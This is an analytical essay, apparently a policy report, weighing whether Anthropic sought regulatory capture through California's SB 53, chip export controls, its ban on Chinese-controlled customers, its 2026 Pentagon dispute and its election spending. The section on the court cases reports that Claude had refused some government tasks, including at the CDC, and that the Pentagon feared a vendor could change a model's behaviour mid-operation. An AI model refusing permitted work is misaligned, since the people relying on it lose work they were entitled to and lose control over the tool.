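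Critics also fear that the compute threshold will reach more companies over time, as Ball warned. Law firm Orrick's guide, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), calls this "scope creep". From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that these take effect only if the legislature adopts them. Earlier drafts of the bill would have let the attorney general redefine which developers were covered.

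Anthropic's requests give this fear some support. A regulator with the power to update the rules could extend them to smaller developers, and Anthropic had complained that the compute threshold might miss powerful models. In 2024 it had asked for a power to raise the threshold, which would have been safer for competitors. Still, lowering the compute threshold alone would subject a startup only to the light duties of the middle tier. California would also have to lower the revenue limit that Anthropic supported to impose the full set of duties on it.

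The trade groups also wanted the law to say plainly that the original developer is not responsible for a model that an unaffiliated company has substantially modified. The enacted text doesn't say this, but it defines a frontier developer by the computing that the developer itself has used or intends to use, which should protect a startup that fine-tunes a large open-weight model. A court could still have to decide how much responsibility the original developer has after such a modification. That uncertainty might make a company like Meta more hesitant to release its models, which would hurt startups that rely on them.

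### How much of this did Anthropic cause?

Sacks called Anthropic "principally responsible" for the states' activity. The chronology of SB 53 weighs against that claim. Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025, and the advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored it. The Senate had passed an earlier version 37 to 0 before Anthropic endorsed the bill. Much of the content came from the expert group that Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047.

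One of that group's three leaders was Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Anthropic later announced that he would join the company as its first chief global affairs officer. Critics may reasonably dislike this, but a later job is weak evidence of earlier influence. The group's report also cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size, whereas Anthropic supported an exemption of that kind.

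Anthropic's support probably mattered most at the end of the legislative process. KQED thought it could help Wiener pass the bill and persuade Newsom, who had vetoed the previous one, to sign it. With a leading developer in favour, Newsom could sign without appearing to side against the whole industry. The Senate gave final approval on 13 September, 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Nobody can say whether Newsom would have signed without Anthropic's support, but he had wanted some law of this kind since 2024.

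Outside California, the case for Anthropic's responsibility is weaker. By early September 2025, New York's legislature had already passed the RAISE Act, which, like SB 53, requires safety frameworks. The version it passed was stricter than SB 53, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal news site Mondaq. Colorado's law dates from 2024 and dealt with discrimination, which is not the danger Anthropic is known for warning about.

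Republicans have also proposed such laws. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, wants AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. He withdrew his bill in 2026 but plans to bring it back. He says states are acting because Congress has not.

Anthropic may have made such bills easier to propose. Legislators can point to it as evidence that large developers can afford to publish safety plans, since it does so and still grows quickly. Amodei made the same argument to KQED. This is real influence, but legislators in many states were already writing AI laws, and 99 senators had voted to let them continue.

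## Chip export controls and the refusal of Chinese-controlled customers

Export controls on AI chips are a harder case for Anthropic's defenders than the state bills, which would have bound Anthropic as well as its American rivals. Anthropic sells no chips, so the controls do it little harm, and they hold back Chinese developers that compete with it.

### The argument about computing power

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, before Anthropic had released a product. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration added the Diffusion Framework, a worldwide licence requirement meant to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through other countries. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), dated 29 April, Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep and strengthen the framework.

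The argument starts from scaling laws, the tendency of AI models to improve as developers train larger ones with more data and computing power. Anthropic cited estimates by the research group Epoch AI that since late 2021 American developers had increased the computing power used to train their models about fivefold each year, and Chinese developers about threefold. If both continued at that rate for three years, the ratio of American to Chinese computing power would grow by a factor of about 4.6. Anthropic also quoted the founder of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as saying that Chinese companies might need up to four times as much computing power as American ones to get the same result.

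In July 2025 Anthropic extended the argument to the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that the administration had blocked in the spring and then decided to allow. Anthropic conceded that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, made chips with more raw power. But the newest models also improve when they use more computing on each question, and how fast a chip reads its memory limits how much computing they can do. No Chinese chip could read its memory as fast as the H20.

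Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, argued for chip export controls before a Senate subcommittee on 2 December 2025. In *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. China already had more electricity and plenty of engineers. He estimated that the best American chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that output of American-designed chips was probably a hundred times China's. Together, those figures imply about 400 times as much new computing capacity, before subtracting American sales to China. He asked the government not to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, which is much more powerful than the H20.

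The argument for export controls depends heavily on timing. Anthropic told the Commerce Department that AI matching Nobel Prize winners in most fields could arrive by 2027, and that the first country to have it would gain a decisive advantage. If that is right, delaying China by a few years is worth a great deal. If such systems are 20 years away, China has time to build its own chip industry, and the controls give it a reason to do so faster.

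Amodei made the point less carefully at Davos in January 2026, after Trump decided to allow H200 sales. He called the decision "crazy" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). The nuclear comparison is the kind of line Sacks complained about, since companies also use these chips to run shopping apps.

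His essay of 30 November 2026 gave a better reason. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) quotes him saying that America could have "the best of both worlds" by combining domestic regulation with strong export controls. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he reasons that a secure lead over China would give American companies room to develop their models more cautiously. This answers the common objection that safety rules would let China win the AI race. Export controls would also protect Anthropic from foreign competitors while it obeyed those rules.

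### Nvidia's answer

Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips and had the most to lose from export controls. Its first public quarrel with Anthropic was over claims about chip smuggling. In *Securing America's Compute Advantage*, a post accompanying the April 2025 comment, Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packed graphics chips alongside live lobsters. An Nvidia spokesperson replied that American firms should innovate rather than "tell tall tales", as Newsio's *Nvidia says Anthropic is telling tall tales* (2025) reported.

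Anthropic's smuggling examples were true but involved small quantities. The National's *How lobsters and prosthetic baby bumps entered the AI chip export debate* (2025) traced them to press reports of 70 graphics cards in a box of lobsters and 200 CPUs (ordinary computer processors) under a false belly. Neither case is strong evidence about the supply of chips for training large models. Anthropic had picked the most colourful examples, and Nvidia used them to dismiss a problem that turned out to be large. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China, including servers full of Nvidia chips. According to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling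 to China.

Huang also criticized the controls themselves, arguing that keeping American chipmakers out of China helps their Chinese competitors and that the world's AI systems should run on American technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, defended the H200 decision in January on similar grounds. Anthropic replied that China would pursue self-reliance whether or not it could buy American chips.

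Events in 2026 gave evidence for both sides. Beijing restricted imports of the H200 even after Washington allowed them, and about 600,000 of the chips sat in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). That supports Anthropic, because American sales hadn't persuaded Beijing to depend on American chips. But Alibaba said it was training its next models on its own chips, and experts told AFP that tighter controls increased Beijing's incentive to speed up such work (The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026)).

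In June 2026 David Feith, a former Trump administration official, told the Senate that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. If Feith's (2026) figures are right, Chinese chips are unlikely to catch up soon, and Huang's worry is more a problem for the 2030s than for the next two years.

### Who gains and who loses

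Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the three months to October 2026, so a ban would cost it revenue. ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China and would lose sales under equipment controls. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai lose computing power for training models.

Chip controls can also hurt American companies. Several leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, and a startup in Ohio can download one instead of paying Anthropic. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that ranked above most of what Anthropic and OpenAI offered, according to ChinaTechNews' *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026). If chip controls delay the next Kimi, that startup loses a cheap alternative to Anthropic, which then has one less competitor. Anthropic may also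 find chips easier to buy when fewer go to China.

According to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026), Amodei claimed at Davos that Anthropic had almost never lost a business contract to a Chinese model. If so, Anthropic gained little from the controls at the time. But he said this six months before Kimi K3, and customers who download a free model don't appear among lost contracts.

After Kimi K3's release, supporters of open models accused Anthropic of pushing the administration to restrict such models. Chen (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO denies seeking open-weights ban, outlines national security priorities* that Amodei denied lobbying for a ban. Opposing chip sales is consistent with accepting open models. But the distinction matters less for Anthropic's business, because chip controls would slow some of the strongest open-weight developers even without a ban.

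Kimi K3 also raises the question of whether the controls work at all, since they were supposed to leave China too short of chips to produce such a model. The most likely explanation is that China was not that short of chips. The Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that rented machines in foreign data centres supplied two fifths of China's AI computing. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes a study that found numerical patterns in Chinese open-weight models, which suggest they were trained on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. Kimi K3 is therefore better evidence that the controls failed to cut off China's access to chips than that computing power doesn't matter, but it should also lower confidence that tighter rules will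 hold.

### Turning away Chinese-controlled customers

Anthropic had never offered Claude in China, but Chinese companies could use it through subsidiaries elsewhere, often in Singapore. On 4 September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) ended this access by barring organisations anywhere that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from China or another unsupported region. The Decoder named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the firms that could lose access.

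Anthropic's main reason for refusing Chinese-controlled customers was that Chinese law can compel them to share data and cooperate with intelligence services. It also said that their owners could use Claude for distillation, training one model to imitate another's output, and then "compete globally" with American companies. The policy therefore also protects Anthropic's own product. Despite its concern about authoritarian control, Anthropic has accepted investment from Gulf states.

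An unnamed Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the policy would affect revenue in the "hundreds of millions" of dollars. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) gives the same range. The estimate comes only from Anthropic, whose announcement gave no figure, and an outsider would need a breakdown of its sales by customers' ownership to check it. The scale is at least plausible, since $200 million would be about 3% of the $7 billion run rate Amodei reported that October, and $900 million would be about 13%.

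Amodei cited the policy to answer the suspicion that he wanted others to bear the cost. In September 2025 he said that Anthropic was asking chipmakers to do only what it did itself, and he denied trying to manipulate the chip market (Washington Technology's *Anthropic CEO sees 3 areas where policymakers can help with AI* (2025)). This is a fair reply to the charge of hypocrisy, but the two sacrifices differ in size, and Anthropic chose its own, whereas export controls are imposed on chipmakers.

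Three months later Chhabra asked Congress and the administration to consider limiting Chinese companies' access to frontier models across the industry. By his account Anthropic was then the only frontier developer with such strict limits, so OpenAI or Google could pick up the customers it had turned away. A law would end that disadvantage. This request comes closer than anything else Anthropic asked for on China to raising its American rivals' costs, although they would lose only the kind of customers Anthropic had already given up.

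### Does this fit the charge better than the state bills?

Chip controls fit the charge of regulatory capture when judged by who benefits. SB 53 put Anthropic in the group of companies it regulates most heavily, while chip controls put almost the whole burden on others. They also deprive foreign competitors of something they need, which is a textbook way to raise rivals' costs. Sacks seems to have noticed this, since in March 2026 he included among Anthropic's aims a system requiring companies to get Washington's permission to sell advanced chips abroad.

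But Anthropic did not create that system. It was already in force when Claude first went on sale, and Anthropic then lost nearly every argument about it for 18 months. In May 2025, weeks after Anthropic's comment, the administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Framework. That summer, the administration reversed its position on H20 sales. Trump announced the H200 sales a week after Chhabra testified against them.

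Nvidia had more success, and is the most obvious example of a company that bent chip policy toward its own sales. In late 2025 it led a lobbying effort, with White House backing, that removed the GAIN AI Act from the annual defence bill. The act would have given American buyers first claim on AI chips. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that the act's sponsor, the Republican senator Jim Banks, later told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it.

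Many people who don't compete with Chinese developers also want the controls. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, both back the current bills. Lawfare describes one of them, the AI Overwatch Act, as "praised by the national security establishment" and criticised by the White House AI czar. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* supports tighter limits on chipmaking equipment, and Chris McGuire, a former Biden official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told ChinaTalk that he wanted the administration to do more. These supporters could all be wrong about China, but their support makes it hard to call the policy a product of Anthropic's interests, because it would have had powerful backers even if Anthropic had never existed.

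Anthropic would profit from the export controls whether or not it believes in them, so we can infer little about its sincerity from its lobbying for them.

### American policy in December 2026

A scandal at Nvidia changed the politics in November 2026. Huang briefly lost his post after reports of affairs, one with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. The authorities were investigating Megaspeed over possible diversion of chips to China. Some American media called the former executive a suspected spy, which AFP could not verify, and Beijing denied trying to spy on Huang. Within days the Commerce Department issued a new rule on rented computing. Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping even licensed chips to China, but did not explain why.

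| Measure | Effect | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips | No sales of the strongest chips to China | In force |
| H200 licensing | Case-by-case approval; volume capped at half of American sales; 25% tariff | In force, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Commerce rule of 16 November | Licences for chips going to five more countries, and for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese firms | In force |
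| AI Overwatch Act | Bars sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months | Cleared for the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips | Cleared for the defence bill |
| Match Act | Tighter limits on chipmaking equipment, including from allied countries | Cleared for the defence bill |

The November rule sets its limit at 12 million points of "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An H200 scores nearly 16,000, so a foreign data centre can rent a Chinese company the equivalent of about 760 H200s before its chips need a licence. ChinaTalk's guests pointed out that the rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States, so Chinese firms might rent from ones in Virginia instead.

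Amodei asked Congress on 30 November to pass all three bills. Three days later Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach them to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. In *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign almost anything in that bill because he wants the military spending.

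## The Pentagon dispute and other clashes with the administration in 2026

Anthropic mostly lost its dispute with Nvidia over chips, but the loss did it little harm. Its dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use Claude put far more at risk. In February 2026, the Trump administration tried to cut Anthropic off from the whole federal government and from every company that does business with the armed forces.

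### Two uses Anthropic refused

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the main facts, which neither side disputes, in her August *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic passed 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 it won the agreement worth up to $200 million that Amodei later cited in his reply to Sacks. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. But they had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human involvement.

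In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two. Other suppliers faced the same demand, because on 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI.

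Amodei gave his reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions by itself, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. A model can read what millions of strangers have posted in public, which no person could do, and a promise to stay within the law gives little protection against uses that legislators never considered.

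The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in either use, and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal anyway, according to the radio station WFMD. If so, the two restrictions would have made little practical difference to the military. The Pentagon objected to a supplier having any say. Michael later testified that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. The Pentagon could reasonably object to this, since an officer under attack could hardly wait for a company to answer the phone. But Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and it had no technical means of enforcing the restrictions.

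Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry to meet defence needs, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were contradictory, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to the armed forces and the second that it was essential to them. Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

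### The designation

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on Truth Social and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. He gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

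OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. In an internal memo that The Information claimed to have obtained, Amodei called the safety arrangements in that deal "safety theater". He also told his staff that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic partly because the company supported AI regulation. This was an interested party's guess, written in anger, and the reasons in the official documents are different.

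Anthropic received formal notices on 4 March that cited two laws. Section 3252, which Congress passed in 2010, covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Section 4713 is part of a 2018 law on supply chains in federal purchasing. The government normally uses such labels for firms with ties to foreign adversaries.

Michael had written a four-page memo to justify the decision. He argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also complained that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

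On the morning of 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael sent Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Michael presumably did not expect Anthropic to sabotage its software, since he was still trying to buy it.

### Two laws, two courts

On 9 March, Anthropic sued in San Francisco over the first law and in Washington over the second. On 26 March, Judge Lin blocked the first designation and Trump's order to federal agencies, CBS News reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*.

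The D.C. Circuit appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the second designation while it heard the case. The United States was by then at war with Iran, and the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtains AI in wartime, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. The ruling left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but able to work for other agencies, according to the government technology site MeriTalk. Defence contractors could still use Claude for non-Pentagon work.

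Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and had backed away from the claim that Anthropic could tamper with copies already in military use. Its only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was a lack of trust, which it based on the company's public criticism. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. She also found that they had denied it a hearing beforehand and acted arbitrarily. The 2010 law did not cover a company like Anthropic, and it gave Hegseth no power to forbid contractors' unrelated business. But the ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier, as MeriTalk noted.

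The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1 on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted by its contract. The 2018 law covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a system, and the majority read that phrase to include ordinary control over the system's design. A company's motive doesn't matter on that reading, and the judges said they had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

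*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains how the majority dealt with the government's concession about tampering. It notes that the court thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The court also cited occasions when Claude had refused government tasks, which Anthropic had since resolved. The refusal that government lawyers kept raising before Lin involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version.

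Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Her reading seems better because every large developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the majority's reading would let a defence secretary blacklist almost any of them. Anthropic argued in October that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*).

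The majority was right that an army has good reason not to rely on software that may refuse an order. But the Pentagon could have solved that problem by ending the contract and buying from another supplier. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, pointed out that the Pentagon had bypassed the usual ways of ending a relationship with a supplier.

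Some of Anthropic's usual opponents took its side in court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs from TechNet and the CCIA, two of the trade groups that had fought SB 53. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed one in their personal capacities. The trade groups' members also sell to the government and could face similar treatment.

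| | Designation under section 3252 | Designation under section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
| Early ruling | Blocked on 26 March | Left in force on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, 25 September, by 2 to 1 |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
| Position in late November 2026 | Struck down | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

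On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November and said the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive.

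A victory might come too late to help Anthropic's military business much. In September the Pentagon said it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products" and had removed them from Maven, the data-analysis system that Palantir runs for it. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as complaining that Anthropic's terms forbade using Claude for battlefield management or weapons development. Those uses are much broader than the two in the court record.

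### The administration turns toward oversight

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other parts of the government were asking for Anthropic's help. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies about Mythos Preview's hacking ability before announcing the model in April. On 17 April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on it. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency and NASA began using the model around then. She treated these dealings as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment", which the whole government was handling.

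That month the administration was planning to review powerful models before their release, but the executive order that Trump issued on 2 June relied heavily on voluntary reviews instead. Every major American developer except Meta has agreed to share its models with the government for these reviews, according to *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!*, an opinion column in the libertarian magazine *Reason*.

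The same month, the administration barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing national security. A Reason column said the block looked more like a vendetta than a policy for the industry, and doubted that it was legal. It also pointed out that the block contradicted an order made up largely of voluntary reviews.

The suspension was also awkward for Anthropic because the company had itself argued for export controls. Six months earlier, Chhabra had asked Congress to consider limiting Chinese companies' access to frontier models. The administration applied a similar idea to customers in every foreign country, including allies, but to only one developer. Anthropic maintained its general support for regulation. In an interview with Reason after the block, Clark explained why he thought the AI industry could not regulate itself. Amodei had called for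 "serious and binding regulation of AI" only a week before the column appeared.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit confirmed the Pentagon's right to treat Anthropic as a security risk. Four days later, Anthropic's relations with the White House were good enough for it to sign an accord there with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

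A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency had opened an investigation covering Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. An open investigation is not evidence of wrongdoing, but a company in control of its regulators would not welcome one.

### Did the Mythos briefings cause the change?

Accusers can make a decent case from the timing of events. Marc Andreessen has said that he and other investors backed Trump in 2024 because Republicans would leave AI alone. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic told officials about a frightening new model, and by May the White House was planning to review models before release. Officials had first heard about the danger from Anthropic, which stood to benefit if they took its warnings seriously.

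But the danger was real, and officials did not have to rely on Anthropic's account of it, because Britain's AI Security Institute had also tested Mythos Preview. Even if Anthropic had briefed nobody, officials would probably have faced the same question within weeks, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also did unusually well in the institute's tests.

Politics was moving in the same direction. Reason cites a national poll in which AI was less popular than Immigration and Customs Enforcement, Trump or Kamala Harris. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed giving the public a 50% stake in the largest AI companies, and Vice President J.D. Vance said Trump was also "supportive of the United States owning these big AI companies". In April, OpenAI called for "common-sense" regulation and added that it did not want to entrench incumbents through regulatory capture. Sacks, the official most opposed to such rules,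 had left his post as special adviser in March.

The briefings therefore probably had more effect on when federal oversight began than on whether it happened at all, and they may explain why it began with cybersecurity. A company that can choose when to tell the government about a dangerous product, and how to describe it, still has some power over what officials do next.

### What this does to the charge

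Anthropic had not captured the Pentagon. It lost a contract and was shut out of a large market, and it told the D.C. Circuit that cancelled contracts could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars or billions. It lost this business over two restrictions in its own contracts, which did not limit what OpenAI and Google could offer the military. OpenAI gained business from the dispute within hours.

These clashes don't clear Anthropic of the charge Sacks made in October 2025, which mostly concerned state laws. A company hated at the Pentagon can still have influence with California's state government. In April 2026, one part of the federal government was even consulting Anthropic while another had it blacklisted. Federal policy also moved some way toward what Anthropic had wanted. Amodei had asked the Senate in 2023 for safety tests during a model's development, and by the autumn of 2026 Washington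 had voluntary reviews and a promise of outside auditors.

An advantage over competitors is harder to find in these measures. A voluntary review can't keep a startup out of the market, and Meta, which has declined to take part, can still release its models. The accord puts no duties on companies that didn't sign. If the accord serves the industry at the public's expense, it does so because its promises are unenforceable, which benefits all six signatories equally.

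The Reason column predicts that regulation will end up fixing the market in favour of the firms now doing well. It quotes Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 remark that a company as large as Facebook has the resources to comply with more rules, while a smaller one may not. The prediction could come true if Congress legally required every developer to undergo the accord's audits, since the cost of an audit is largely fixed. Neither the voluntary reviews nor the accord imposed such a requirement in 2026.

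The warnings behind the charge of regulatory capture were also used against Anthropic. In November a think tank allied with Trump urged the D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case, citing the company's statements about the threat that frontier AI poses to the world (Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). Anthropic has spent years telling officials that nobody fully understands how these models behave, which gives the Pentagon's lawyers a strong argument against letting a private company decide what a military model will refuse to do.

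## Political spending in the 2026 elections

On 12 February 2026, two weeks before Hegseth's deadline, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. That was about 22 times what the company had spent on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2025. Public First Action belongs to one of two networks of political groups that fought over AI policy in the 2026 elections. AI investors and the president of OpenAI provided most of the money for the other network, Leading the Future.

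### What each kind of group must disclose

A super PAC has no spending limit, but it may not coordinate its advertising with a candidate and must disclose its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). A 501(c)(4) non-profit, named after a section of the tax code, is an advocacy group that can run polls, hold events and advertise about issues. It may take part in elections as long as they are not its main activity, and it can keep its donors secret. If it gives money to a super PAC, the super PAC's filings show only the non-profit's name.

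In April 2026, Anthropic also created AnthroPAC, an ordinary PAC, which can give directly to candidates. Employees fund it and may each contribute up to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future began in August 2025, after several states had passed or considered AI laws. It wants light regulation and one national standard that overrides those laws. Sledge (2026) explains in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that it followed the example of Fairshake, a super PAC for the cryptocurrency industry. The method is to build a very large fund, then spend some of it against candidates who favour unwelcome regulation and the rest on friendly candidates in both parties.

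Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna together gave $25 million, according to FEC filings cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Other donors included Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, and Ron Conway, an investor whom supporters of SB 1047 suspected of influencing Newsom's veto.

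In April 2026 Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. The main committee's filings show only $50.3 million for 2025 (HR NEWS, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, 2026) and another $25 million for the first quarter of 2026 (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). The rest was probably a mixture of pledges and money that went to affiliates. Some of it never arrived, because Brockman later backed out of a planned second gift of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected.

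| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Non-profit | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Funds it claimed | Over $140 million by April 2026 | Over $80 million by June 2026 |
| Spending on the elections | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
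| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The last two rows come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. Meta's own super PACs were for state elections, so none of the congressional totals include their spending.

### Public First and Anthropic's gifts

Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First to counter Leading the Future. The two networks disagree less than their advertising suggests. According to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, both accept some guardrails, including protections for children online, and they differ most over whether a federal standard should override state laws.

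In its February announcement, Anthropic (2026) cited a poll in which 69% of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. It complained that "vast resources" had gone to organisations opposed to such efforts, and said it did not want to sit on the sidelines. Both Anthropic and Public First Action supported transparency rules for frontier developers, export controls on chips, rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks, and a federal framework that would override state laws only if it was stronger. Anthropic denied that any of this was for its own benefit or meant to hold back smaller developers, and said transparency rules should cover only the companies with the most powerful models.

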